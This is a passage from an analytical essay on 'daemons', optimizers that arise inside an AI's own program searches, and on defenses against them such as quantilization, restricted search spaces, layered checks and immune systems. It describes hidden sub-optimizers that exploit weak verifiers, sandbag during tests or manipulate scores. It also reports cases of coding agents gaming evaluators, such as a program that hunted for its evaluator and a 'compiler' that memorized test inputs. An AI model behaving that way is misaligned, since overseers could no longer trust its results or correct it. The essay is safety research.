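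This is a good way to tell competition from mere trapping, but it answers only part of the objection. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that represents an objective and searches for ways to achieve it. Natural selection and the competition among ridges do neither, so the critic is right that Wentworth's patterns aren't optimizers in this sense. They might still lead to one through several steps.

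| Step | What has demonstrated it |
|---|---|
| The pattern affects the search in a way that keeps the pattern in use | H59 in EURISKO; probably Tessellating Hills |
| Varying copies compete, and later copies inherit improvements | Tierra; the soups of self-copying programs |
| The pattern compares possible actions by a criterion it represents | None of these systems |
| It uses this ability to keep or extend its influence over the search | None of these systems |

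Compact copiers replaced long ones, which is clear evidence of the second step because selection improved how the programs copied themselves. This is still far from planning. The programs were only 32 or 64 bytes long, and a copying loop works equally well on any partner, so a program had little to gain by considering alternatives. The toy model in the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers supports this, since it favors internal search only when one program has to handle many different situations. A pattern would probably need more space and a much more varied environment before planning helped it persist.

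A superintelligence might run large programs on difficult problems, and some of them could plan from the start because the AI wrote them that way. These programs would not need the slow development that took life from chemistry to brains. If they could also influence which programs the AI kept, selection might favor the ones that used their planning to stay in use, even if the AI had given none of them that goal. This seems a more plausible route to a runtime daemon than a ridge or a copying loop that gradually becomes intelligent.

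Existing experiments have shown the parts of this route only separately. The self-copying programs controlled their own spread but could not plan. The search programs in AlphaEvolve could compare options, but the system controlled which programs survived. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine came closest to combining planning with control over their own spread. They could plan, and each wrote the code of its successors, but they could not change the rules for keeping agents or choosing parents. No program in these experiments searched for ways to keep its place in the search that had produced it.

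## Whether the searching system can see through its own daemons

If an AI's search produced a program that tried to avoid being replaced, the AI would have a large advantage over it, because the program would do all of its thinking on the AI's hardware, where the AI could in principle read every step. Whether a daemon escapes notice therefore depends on how much the AI can learn from a computation by running it. Jessica Taylor wrote two posts on this question in February 2017 that reach quite different conclusions.

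### Why an ideal agent would not need advice

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, which Taylor describes as mostly a restatement of Christiano's ideas, an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have good reason to provide a working rocket, since it could serve their goals too, but their design might include robots programmed to pursue those goals.

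Taylor finds it strange that thinking about aliens who are thinking about rockets would produce better rockets than just thinking about rockets. The agent does all the computing either way. If the aliens calculate how much fuel the trip needs, the agent has carried out that calculation and should be able to learn the result. An ideal agent would collect all such facts, ignore the aliens' recommendation and choose a design by its own standards, so the aliens could not manipulate it.

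Suppose the aliens calculate that three designs would reach Neptune and recommend the third, which carries the robots. An agent that reads only the recommendation builds the third design, but one that reads the calculations knows that the first also works and builds that instead. The same applies to any program that an AI runs. If a scheduling program predicts that orders will double on Friday, an AI that can read this prediction can use it to make its own schedule.

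### A rocket that the agent cannot design for itself

Taylor also built a toy model in which the agent cannot see what the aliens know. The model uses a hash function $h$, which scrambles its input so that the only practical way to find an input with a particular kind of output is to try a great many inputs. Each rocket design is a string of bits, $x$. The rocket flies if $h(x)$ begins with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the first bit of $x$ is 1. The agent prefers a loyal rocket, but it cares more about whether the rocket flies.

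The simulated mind knows two designs that fly, one loyal and one treacherous, and the agent knows neither. Finding a working design by trial would take the agent about $2^{100}$ attempts, or 40 trillion years at a billion per second. But it can check whether a design flies with a single calculation. The simulated mind sends the treacherous design, and the agent confirms that it flies and builds it.

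The agent can see that the first bit is 1, so it has not been fooled. Suppose it values a loyal rocket at 10, a treacherous one at 7 and no rocket at 0. It accepts the treacherous rocket because it has no way to get a loyal one, and inspecting the design more carefully would not change that. With a real rocket, the agent might also overlook the treachery, which could be somewhere among millions of details.

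Taylor assumes that both sides follow causal decision theory, which evaluates each option by what it would cause from that point on. Once the treacherous design has arrived, refusing it would only leave the agent without a rocket. An agent that had committed in advance to refusing such designs might have received the loyal one. This would work only if the simulated mind knew about the commitment and preferred a loyal rocket to none.

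The simpler solution is to read the two designs out of the simulation. Taylor says it would be "pretty weird" if an idealized agent couldn't do this, and the conclusion that ideal agents are safe depends on that judgment. It is much less obvious that a real AI could do it. The simulated mind must store the designs somewhere, but the AI may not know where to look or how to decode them. In the worst case, which worried Christiano in *Open question*, the mind's workings are cryptographically scrambled.

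### Traders in a logical inductor

Something similar happens in a logical inductor, an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the share's price is 50 cents, the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 50%.

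The traders in this market are computer programs. Roughly, the market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in a reasonable time and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that computable markets of this kind exist for any deductive process, meaning a procedure that proves more and more statements over time. The known method combines the bets of an ever-growing number of programs and is far too slow to use.

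Suppose shares in "this 500-digit number is prime" cost 10 cents. A trader with a fast test for primes finds that the number is prime and buys shares until the price reaches 95 cents. The inductor's belief is now nearly right, but the only information it received was that someone was buying. Taylor points out that the trader had the fact first, and the inductor could take account of it only through the trader's "messages", which are its trades.

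A trader with another goal could use this position. When it pushes a price the wrong way, it loses money once the deductive process settles the question, so it cannot keep lying forever. But the definition only rules out traders that make unlimited profits. A trader could still spend a limited budget on something other than profit, such as getting the AI to build a copy of it. It would lose the least money by lying about statements that the deductive process never settles, much as manipulators in the Solomonoff prior could safely lie about actions that the AI never takes.

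Taylor suggested that a better design might update on every fact computed anywhere inside it, so that no part would have information that the whole lacked. This would fail if simulating agents with other goals were the most efficient way to learn certain facts about something other than those agents, and if there were no way to learn the facts directly from the agents' thoughts. Taylor thought this would be an interesting exception to the orthogonality thesis, presumably because agents with particular goals could then acquire some knowledge more efficiently than agents with other goals.

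One commenter gave an everyday example of the problem. An agent needs about $2^n$ steps to answer a question properly, but it has an algorithm it only partly understands that gives nearly the same answer in about $n^2$ steps, with a small bias of unknown direction. For $n = 60$, at a billion steps per second, the proper method takes 36 years and the shortcut takes a few millionths of a second. The commenter thought it made sense to presume that the shortcut is an enemy that knows something the agent does not.

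Another participant suspected that whatever reason the agent had for trusting the shortcut would also let it learn the facts behind the answer. The reply was that learning them might take as unreasonably long as the proper method. A further comment suggested that extracting the information was probably possible but would conflict with running efficiently. Nobody in the exchange proved this, but it identifies the weak point in Taylor's first argument. An AI can have complete access to a computation and still need more work to understand it than the shortcut saved.

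### The case for an immune system

In a second post, Taylor accepts that the first argument is probably not true in general, and concludes that the most efficient agents will have daemons and spend some resources on an "immune system" to control them. Taylor pictures an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top, subagents with subgoals below it, and their own subagents below them. Each level adds a chance for a goal to become corrupted and produce a daemon.

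Taylor also suspects that an AI can have at least one effective defense against daemons and still be as efficient as possible. If daemons take over an AI, they face the same problem, because they need subagents to get anything done and those subagents could overthrow them. Unless they have defenses of their own, other daemons will replace them. This either continues forever or ends with an agent whose defenses work. Taylor acknowledges that the argument is not very formal.

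The analogy is with cancer in whales. Cancer can take over a whale's body, but it cannot then gather food, and it would need protection against cancers of its own. Any organism that lived as whales do would have to devote resources to preventing cancer, so cancer puts whales at no particular disadvantage compared with other creatures that might live the same way.

This argument works well for competition between kinds of agents, but it is much less reassuring about any single agent. A whale species can survive even though some whales die of cancer. If people rely on a single superintelligence and its daemons overthrow it, it hardly helps them that those daemons will have the same trouble with their own subagents. The argument shows that effective defenses probably exist, but the AI still has to find them before it needs them.

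An immune system can also guard against the wrong dangers. Taylor considers an agent that runs on a real computer but whose goal concerns only an idealized one, which never makes hardware errors. The agent would protect itself against subagents that its approximate calculations might corrupt, but it would ignore the "row hammer" attack, in which a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. A daemon could exploit this physical fault, so a hardware failure might be deliberate rather than random. A superintelligence with sound goals cares about the real world, so it should avoid this mistake as long as it counts its own hardware as part of that world.

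### What layers of security would cost

Taylor illustrates the expense with human society. In the example, the world spends 10% more on security to stop nations from taking over, each nation spends 10% more to stop its cities, each city spends 10% more to stop individuals, and so on down to the organelles inside cells. If the costs multiply, seven levels make everything cost $1.1^7 \approx 1.95$ times as much, rather than 10% more.

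| Extra security at each level | Total cost with 7 levels | Total cost with 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07 times | 1.22 times |
| 10% | 1.95 times | 6.7 times |
| 50% | 17 times | 3,300 times |

The extra computation may not multiply from level to level. Suppose an AI runs each calculation 10% longer to make it harder to corrupt, and every step in it is a calculation by a subagent that takes the same precaution. There are then 1.1 times as many steps and each takes 1.1 times as much computation, so two levels take 21% more. But if every subagent only uses 10% more computation to check its own work, the whole system uses 10% more however many levels it has. Taylor was unsure how realistic the multiplying version is.

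A superintelligence far ahead of any rival could probably tolerate using twice as much computation. Using 6.7 times as much would be harder to justify, especially if a less scrupulous competitor had no such overhead. Taylor accepted that it might be worth giving up some efficiency for safety, but wanted an argument that this would not cripple the agent. The overhead also matters for theory, because if it keeps growing with the size of the task, nobody can prove that a safe system is always within some fixed factor of the fastest one.

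Christiano replied that even an overhead that grows only with the logarithm of the system's complexity would be a "dealbreaker" for a proof of this kind. But he thought it quite unlikely that the overhead would be large enough to be an unrecoverable problem in practice.

### Daemons all the way down, or none at all

Christiano also found it relatively plausible that the chain of takeovers never ends and it is "daemons all the way down". Suppose an agent loses control to its own daemons one time in ten, and takes over some other agent equally often. Its losses and gains balance on average, so it may accept the risk. It would mainly worry about daemons that cheat by building immune systems, because they could take over others without being taken over themselves. Christiano expected these daemons to lose anyway in a sufficiently competitive internal environment.

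If the burden of immune systems also grew with complexity, agents would serve a compromise among the values efficient daemons tend to have, and human values would not have a large share in it. Christiano considered this the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to fail, because not every goal could then survive in a highly capable agent.

A superintelligence with sound goals has no reason to accept this bargain. It did not come to power by overthrowing another system, and the people it serves gain nothing when daemons with unrelated goals prosper somewhere else. It would have to be one of Christiano's cheats and devote resources to its own defenses. It also decides how its searches work, so it can make them less competitive. Christiano's argument is strongest where outside rivalry forces the AI to use the most efficient methods whatever their side effects.

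Another commenter doubted that a well-constructed mind would develop sophisticated daemons. The low-level systems of the human brain, such as those that handle vision, never seem to attempt a takeover. The commenter considered it pure speculation to attribute certain psychological disorders to daemons, and thought it would be silly to call an optical illusion a daemon.

The example shows that a mind can contain powerful specialized parts without constant conflict between them. But these parts do very narrow jobs and, as far as anyone knows, don't make long-term plans. A brain also cannot write a thousand new programs in an afternoon and install the best one. The comparison is therefore reassuring about an AI's image recognition, but much less reassuring about a planner that the AI finds by searching over programs and puts in charge of its computing resources.

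### Why an AI should not depend on outsmarting its parts

The part of a system that guards against daemons has to keep up with them, so its design needs robustness to relative scale. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of an AI in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much more capable than the verifier, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

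Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If the suggester tries 100 harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. If it tries a million, about 100 get through, and the verifier would have to err 10,000 times less often to bring the risk back to 1%. So an AI becomes less safe if it gives its planner more computing power without improving its checks, even though neither part's goal has changed.

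Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem between two parts of an agent. One part tries to form accurate beliefs, and the other makes plans and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the planning part gets too capable, it may try to make the beliefs more flattering instead of improving its results. They admit that treating the two parts as separate agents isn't particularly realistic. They prefer a unified system that does not work against itself, because it would have no such conflict to win.

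In the comments on Garrabrant's post, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as the problems of making a whole system stronger or weaker. Shimi saw no general reason to expect a system's parts to differ greatly in power, especially when developers train them the same way. The objection is fair for training, but a runtime search selects candidates for being good at something, and an AI may give most of its computing power to whichever candidate is working on the hardest problem.

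Another commenter on *Robustness to Scale* was ambivalent about the idea because developers can often gather strong empirical evidence about it. An AI could similarly test its verifier against its suggester before trusting either. This should work well if the suggester does its best, but less well with a downstream daemon, which might perform below its real ability until the tests were over.

Garrabrant also asks what happens when a system becomes weaker than its designers intended. An AI might predict what people would approve of and act only on those predictions. This could be safe if the predictions were perfect, but small errors may multiply when many predicted people consult one another, until the system is pursuing something that looks random. An AI's defenses against daemons could have the same weakness. If the AI can recognize daemons only at its full computing power, a program that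 controls how it divides that power can escape detection without outsmarting it, by leaving the checks too little to run on. A check that halts the search whenever it lacks computing power would be safer.

### Selecting less strongly

Whether the system can see through its daemons doesn't matter in a search that cannot produce one. Arbital's entry on daemons requires only one of its four conditions to hold for each search, so an AI can use different conditions for different searches. Each condition limits what a search can do.

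One possibility is that the optimization pressure is too weak to create daemons, and that the AI reliably knows this. According to the entry, the pressure seemed too weak in every system that existed in about 2016, though those systems didn't know it. Searches like AlphaEvolve's have since produced programs that search, so nobody can still assume the pressure is too weak, although none of those programs is known to have had a goal of its own.

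Taylor had already proposed a way to limit the pressure deliberately, called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces. The AI starts with a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives each candidate a probability. For actions, $\gamma$ might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. The AI ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $f$, which is the top 10% when $f = 0.1$.

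Let $c(a)$ be the amount by which the score overestimates the real value of candidate $a$, and assume that it is never negative. Let $c$ be its average over the base distribution. Restricting the choice to the top fraction makes each remaining candidate at most $1/f$ times as likely as before, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overestimate}] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{f}\,c(a) = \frac{c}{f},$$

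where $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer picks $a$. Choosing from the top 10% can cost at most 10 times as much as trusting the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on its costs achieves a higher expected score.

The result applies to daemons if we let $c(a)$ be 1 for a daemon and 0 for everything else. If one candidate in a million is a daemon, picking at random from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of selecting one. This is true however clever the daemons are and however well they behave in tests, as long as they cannot interfere with the ranking or the random choice. Most other defenses get weaker as the daemon gets smarter, but this one depends only on how common daemons are among the candidates.

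This also makes the AI very unlikely to find anything rare. Suppose that one candidate design in a billion is a working fusion reactor. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has only a 1 in 10 million chance of choosing one. To have a good chance, it would need to set $f$ near one in a billion, but then the upper bound on the probability of selecting a daemon rises above 1 and rules nothing out. One critic argued on similar grounds that quantilizing is practically the same as perfect optimization over a restricted set of short strategies, and so adds little to older proposals for limiting an AI's outputs.

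That criticism underestimates how much safety the base distribution can provide. If the AI generates designs carefully enough that one in 20 works, and daemons are still one in a million, it can pick at random from the top 5% with at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of a daemon. Most of the safety then comes from how the AI generates its candidates. The AI needs good reason to believe that daemons are that rare, and testing the candidates may not reveal this.

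An agent that settles for a good-enough plan might build another agent that optimizes without limit, since that is an effective way to reach its target. A quantilizer avoids this if delegating to such an agent is very unusual in its base distribution. But in a search over programs, it might not be unusual. A language model trained on ordinary software will readily write a planner, so if an AI used that model as its source of candidates, planners would be among the normal ones.

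Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, probably because the selection compounds. If an agent makes ten choices in a row and picks each from the top 10%, a particular sequence can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A search that refines its candidates over ten rounds has the same problem unless the AI limits the total selection across all rounds.

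### Restricting what a search can find

An AI can also limit its search to things that could not be daemons. Arbital's condition is that the candidates are not Turing-complete (able to express any computation) and that the restricted space cannot contain a daemon, however hard the AI optimizes. Its example is a neural network with three layers, no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons. Information passes through such a network once, in three steps, so the network has little opportunity to propose an option, evaluate it and try again.

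This is the most dependable of the four conditions, since selection cannot find something that isn't in the search space. Most ordinary searches already meet it, such as those for a route, a set of numbers or the shape of a wing. An AI that relied only on this condition could not search for general-purpose software, or for any tool that has to handle situations its designer did not foresee. It would have to write such tools itself or do without them.

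The restriction has to cover both the result and how the AI uses it. A network without loops effectively gains one if the AI keeps feeding its output back in as input, which is how language models write long texts. Simple parts can also combine into something complicated, as in the Game of Life. An AI that combined thousands of harmless parts by trial and error would be searching over the combinations, and some of those might be able to plan.

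### Understanding daemons well enough to avoid them

Arbital's third condition is that the AI understands optimization and the danger of daemons well enough to reliably avoid creating anything outside itself that reasons. Read literally, this would not cover the entry's own example of a daemon, which arose from a system inside the AI, so the condition presumably has to include internal systems too.

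A superintelligence should be better at detecting its own daemons than almost any method people could apply on its behalf. The difficulty is deciding what to forbid. The entry warns about the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which a search barred from one solution finds the most similar one that the rule still allows. If the AI rejects every program that keeps an explicit list of plans with a score for each, the search may return one that compares plans in some less obvious way. The Sokoban network, whose plans researchers had to trace through dozens of channels, is an example of what this could look like.

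One skeptic in a related discussion compared daemons to code injection, an attack in which a program executes input as instructions. Security engineers have no deep theory of code injection and rely on practices that each prevent particular kinds of it, so software advertised as completely immune sounds like "snake oil". If daemons are like this, an AI could make them rare but would struggle to be sure it had excluded every kind. Requiring a proof about each program would give that assurance only for the few tasks that have an exact specification.

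How much capability the AI loses depends on how cautious it is. If it refuses to create any other reasoner, it has to do all of its thinking itself. It could not leave a planner in charge of a spacecraft that its signals take hours to reach, or let a factory controller solve problems on its own. If it allows only some reasoners, it keeps more of these abilities but depends on choosing correctly which ones to allow.

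### Creating only subagents that share everything

The remaining condition permits reasoners only if they have all of the AI's goals and safety properties. Arbital describes an AI that has a low impact on the world, does not optimize too hard, works only on its current task and stops when somebody presses a shutdown button. Every subagent it creates must have the same properties and stop at the press of the same button. Otherwise a person could shut down a house-building AI while its purchasing program kept signing contracts from a rented server.

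Some safety properties no longer hold when an AI creates subagents that follow the same rules. Suppose an AI may take at most 1% of a river's water, and it creates 200 subagents with the same limit. Together, the subagents would be allowed to take twice the river's water. They need a shared limit of 1%, which would be 0.005% each if divided equally. The entry applies this to optimization by requiring that subagents not optimize too hard in conjunction with the original AI. If the AI picks a plan from the top 10% and a subagent picks a way to carry it out from the top 10%, the bound on hidden harm is 100 times the base level instead of 10 times.

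The condition gives up much of the benefit of dividing the work. A stair planner that cares about everything the AI cares about needs nearly as much knowledge as the AI, and it has to consult the other subagents before using up a shared allowance. It may also reject a clever staircase because it cannot tell how it would affect the rest of the house. This loss seems reasonable for a few important subagents but large for millions of small ones.

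Sharing its goals with subagents protects the AI only from subagents it knows it is creating. An AI that writes a planner on purpose can at least try to give the planner its own goals, but if a search returns a program that the AI takes for a simple scheduling rule, the AI has no reason to ask what the program's goals are. The AI therefore has to be able to recognize optimizers before it can rely on sharing its goals with them.

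## Whether the risk grows over a long deployment

A superintelligence may work for decades with a growing supply of computing power, so a danger that is negligible in its first week could become serious later. Whether more search means more daemons may depend on how the search grows. An AI can search deeper, reaching programs that take longer to find, or more broadly, choosing the best of more candidates. It can also search more often, or keep more of what its searches produce.

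### Searching deeper

Suppose an AI's computing budget for a search grows tenfold every year. A search that works through programs one after another, like Levin search, needs twice as many steps for each additional bit of program length. Since $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$, it can reach programs about 3.3 bits longer each year. If a daemon is 20 bits too long for the search to reach today, the search will reach it in about six years, when the budget is a million times larger.

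This matters only if the AI doesn't find a harmless solution first, because after that it has little reason to continue. In the earlier Levin search example, the direct solver took $2^{50}$ steps to reach and the optimizer took $2^{55}$. If the AI can run $2^{35}$ steps today, it will reach the direct solver in about four and a half years and stop there. On the harder problem, the direct solver took $2^{70}$ steps, which would take the AI ten and a half years to reach. It would find the optimizer first, since that is still six years away.

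Few practical searches go through programs blindly. Suppose each round of a search tries ten variants of the best program so far and keeps the best of them. If the improvements build on one another, six rounds, or 60 programs, can be enough to find a combination of features that only one random program in a million has. Such a search might take an afternoon instead of six years to find a daemon 20 bits away. But this works only if partial progress raises the score, and a half-formed planner may be useless.

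*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares guided and unguided search for programs that manage a mobile network. Each run generated 64 programs with the same language model. Prompting the model repeatedly without feedback brought little improvement after the first few programs, while all three methods that fed scores back into the search kept finding better ones.

The gain from extra depth also varies a lot. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, varying the number of separate starts and the number of rounds. The best way to divide a fixed budget depended on the strategy, the task and the size of the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one start was best with forty. A forecast such as "3.3 bits a year" is therefore unreliable for any search that learns from its own results.

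*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents replace dubious solutions with sound ones when they search for longer. Each agent received a specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. The gap between visible and hidden test results did not disappear as the search continued, and the worst cases often became more severe. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

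Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, but an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would have the same gap. Their results are better evidence that tests miss problems than that programs have goals of their own. More capable models had smaller gaps, which is mildly encouraging about a superintelligence, though even the strongest had some gap.

### Choosing the best of more candidates

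When an AI scores $n$ candidates and keeps the best one, we can measure how far this moves the result from a random pick. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which in this case is

$$D = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

$D$ is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. To derive the formula, let $u$ be the fraction of possible candidates that score lower than the chosen one. If the choice is random, all values of $u$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Taking the best of $n$ multiplies the likelihood of each value by $n u^{n-1}$, and $D$ is the average logarithm of this factor. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$, $D = \ln n - (n-1)/n$.

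The pressure is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 12.8 for a million, so a thousandfold increase in candidates only about doubles it. (The figure of 5.9 nats is 8.5 bits, slightly less than the 10 bits we get by just counting candidates, because the best of 1,000 is not always in the top thousandth.)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, because repeated candidates reduce the pressure. If a model can produce only two answers, each half the time, picking the best of 1,000 applies no more than 0.69 nats of pressure. The 0.69 figure follows from another bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), which depends on how likely each answer was to begin with.

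The classic measurements of what this pressure does to quality are from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one large model define the true quality of answers and trained other models, most of them much smaller, to imitate its judgments. They then selected answers by the imitators' scores. As $n$ grew, true quality rose, reached a peak and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the pressure, it followed

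$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scoring model. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which takes four times the pressure. For example, if quality is highest when choosing among 19 answers, the improvement is gone by about 8,100 answers. Larger scoring models held up better under pressure. Using a larger model to write the answers barely changed the peak's position.

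*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) traces the problem to errors in the tail of the distribution, where answers are unusual and the scores are least reliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that a small language model's accuracy on school math problems peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when they chose the highest-scoring of 512 answers. On harder reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

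Their remedy is to penalize unusual answers. They train a second network to predict some of the scoring model's internal values on typical answers. This network predicts badly on atypical answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. Accuracy with 512 answers rose to 81.1% on the school math problems and 11.0% on the reasoning problems. Ignoring the original scores and taking the most typical answer did even better on the reasoning problems, at 22.1%. An AI could screen programs in a similar way, which would probably remove many accidental failures. But the screen would miss a daemon that looked like ordinary software, and it might reject some brilliant but unusual programs.

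In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that, as $n$ grows, average quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once, but the theorem seems to need a further condition. Suppose that the top 0.1% of candidates by score are good, the next 9.9% are bad, the next 40% are good and the rest are bad. The chance of a good result is 40% for a single candidate, 61% for the best of 3, 7% for the best of 30 and 63% for the best of 1,000, so quality turns twice. Without such a condition, an AI that increases $n$ until quality begins to fall can't be sure that it has found the best setting, and quality that has recovered from one dip could fall again.

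Khalaf and colleagues also propose picking an answer at random, with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top one. When they made the scores misleading only for the top 5% of answers, this raised average quality by about 10% once there were around 50 answers to choose from. They need a sample of reliably rated answers to set the strength of the preference, and from a sample of a few thousand they would learn nothing about a daemon that appears once in a billion candidates.

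### Four ways for a measure to fail

These experiments all concern Goodhart's law. Demski and Garrabrant, drawing on earlier work by Garrabrant and David Manheim, describe four mechanisms behind it.

The regressional kind is the optimizer's curse. If a coach picks basketball players by height, the team will be less skilled than their height suggests, because skill also depends on other things. Statistics can often correct for this. Suppose the true values are near zero and every measurement is too high or too low by exactly 10. A reading of 10.5 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.5, so someone who knows the pattern of errors can still find the best candidate.

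Causal failures come from acting on a correlation as though the causation ran the other way, as when somebody carries an umbrella to make it rain. Extremal failures occur when a relationship holds for ordinary candidates but not extreme ones. For instance, longer answers may usually be better, but only up to a certain length. Adversarial failures occur when something intelligent, such as a daemon, manipulates the measure.

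Demski and Garrabrant think the four kinds tend to appear in this order as optimization gets stronger. Noise matters in any selection, while extreme candidates take more searching to find. Adversaries that the system's own search produces come last, because only a powerful enough search can find them. They also have a reason to wait until the test is over, so weaker searches give little warning of them. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in their curves mainly to extremal failures. They didn't expect to see adversarial failures because their models were too weak, and they warned that their formulas might stop working once models became capable of adversarial behavior.

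The order is plausible for a search that starts with simple candidates and gradually finds more capable ones. It is less dependable if capable candidates are available from the start, as when an AI simulates a rival in detail.

A recent case falls between the extremal and adversarial kinds. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), a language model wrote programs for a cloud-scheduling task. Genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01 and cheating ones typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. One program searched the functions that had called it for names such as "eval" and "runner", and tried to use these to score several solutions itself and submit the best.

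This program ran a search that optimized for the evaluator's score instead of good scheduling. But the search that found the program also optimized for that score, and the program could do nothing without an evaluator to call. So this is a clear case of a search finding an optimizer that exploits its test, but the program is not a daemon with plans for what happens after the test.

### Searching more often

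Let $p$ be the chance that a single search ends badly, with all six links of the daemon argument holding. If the searches are independent, the chance of at least one bad outcome in $N$ searches is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

For $p = 10^{-9}$, this is about 1% after ten million searches, 10% after a hundred million and 63% after a billion. An AI would take about 270 years to reach a billion searches at 10,000 a day, but about 28 hours at 10,000 a second.

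The same arithmetic appears in writing about human extinction. *What is existential security*, a post about Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, notes that even a very low annual risk, if it stays constant, practically guarantees a catastrophe eventually.

The chance is unlikely to be equal for every search. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied language models that behave well in a few hundred tests but may then have to answer billions of questions. They give each question its own probability $p_i$ of a harmful answer, so the total risk is

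$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i).$$

A few searches often account for most of the risk. Suppose an AI runs a million searches, one with a 10% chance of producing a daemon and the rest with a one-in-a-trillion chance each. Nearly all the danger comes from that one search, so the AI would reduce the risk far more by examining it closely than by checking every search slightly better.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of failure on any question in a sample grows predictably with the size of the sample. They estimated the probability for each question in a small test, fitted a line to the ten highest, and extended it to larger samples. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. An AI could try to forecast its own failures this way, but the method works only if somebody can recognize the failures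 and later questions resemble the earlier ones, and daemons might satisfy neither condition.

The chance per search may also fall as the AI gains experience. Suppose it is 1% for the first search.

| Chance on search number $n$ | At least one daemon in 1,000 searches | In a billion searches | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 99.996% | Practically certain | 100% |
| 1% divided by $n$ | 7.2% | 19% | 100% |
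| 1% divided by $n^2$ | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

In the middle row, every tenfold increase in the number of searches adds about 0.023 to the expected number of daemons. The total grows without limit, so a daemon is certain to appear eventually, although even $10^{30}$ searches bring the chance to only about 50%. In the last row the total is bounded, because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ adds up to $\pi^2/6$. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) gives the general rule that if risk falls with time like $t^{-\alpha}$, the total is bounded only when $\alpha$ is greater than 1.

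This rule helps in assessing the argument in *Designing for perpetual control* that a machine that keeps modifying itself will eventually reach an unsafe state if only a tiny fraction of its possible paths are safe. However long the machine runs, the conclusion follows only if the chance of a fatal change doesn't fall too quickly. One reply to the post objected that the same logic would apply to humanity, which also never stops learning. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that either humanity or the machine is safe.

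### Detection, recovery and shared mistakes

An AI may catch a daemon before it does lasting damage. Suppose each search has a probability $p = 10^{-9}$ of producing a daemon. If the AI's checks catch 99% of daemons, the chance that at least one goes uncaught in a billion searches falls from 63% to about 1%. But that chance rises back to 63% after a hundred billion searches, so checks that never improve only postpone the problem.

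Fairly slow improvement may be enough to keep eventual failure from being certain. Sandberg and Armstrong consider an individual who survives by keeping backup copies and replacing any that disappear. If each of $N$ copies has an independent chance $\mu$ of disappearing in a given period, the chance of losing all of them in that period is $\mu^N$. With a fixed number of copies, the individual eventually loses them all. But there is some chance of surviving forever if the number of copies grows with time $t$ like $\log_a t$, for any $a$ between 1 and $1/\mu$.

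The same calculation applies to checks. Suppose that each check independently misses 10% of daemons, and the AI runs about $\log_5 n$ checks on search number $n$. The chance that all of them miss a daemon is then about $n^{-1.43}$, which falls fast enough that the sum over all searches stays bounded. The billionth search would need only about 13 checks, a small overhead compared with that of security measures that multiply at every level of a system.

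However, this depends on the checks being independent. One daemon in a million might exploit a weakness that all the checks share, such as a hardware fault or a mistaken idea of what a planner looks like. The combined miss rate could then never fall below one in a million, however many checks the AI added, and the total risk would again grow without limit unless daemons became rarer. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common causes of failure to dominate in practice. In their model, the system that detects and replaces lost copies can also fail, and they suggest having several independent systems of this kind.

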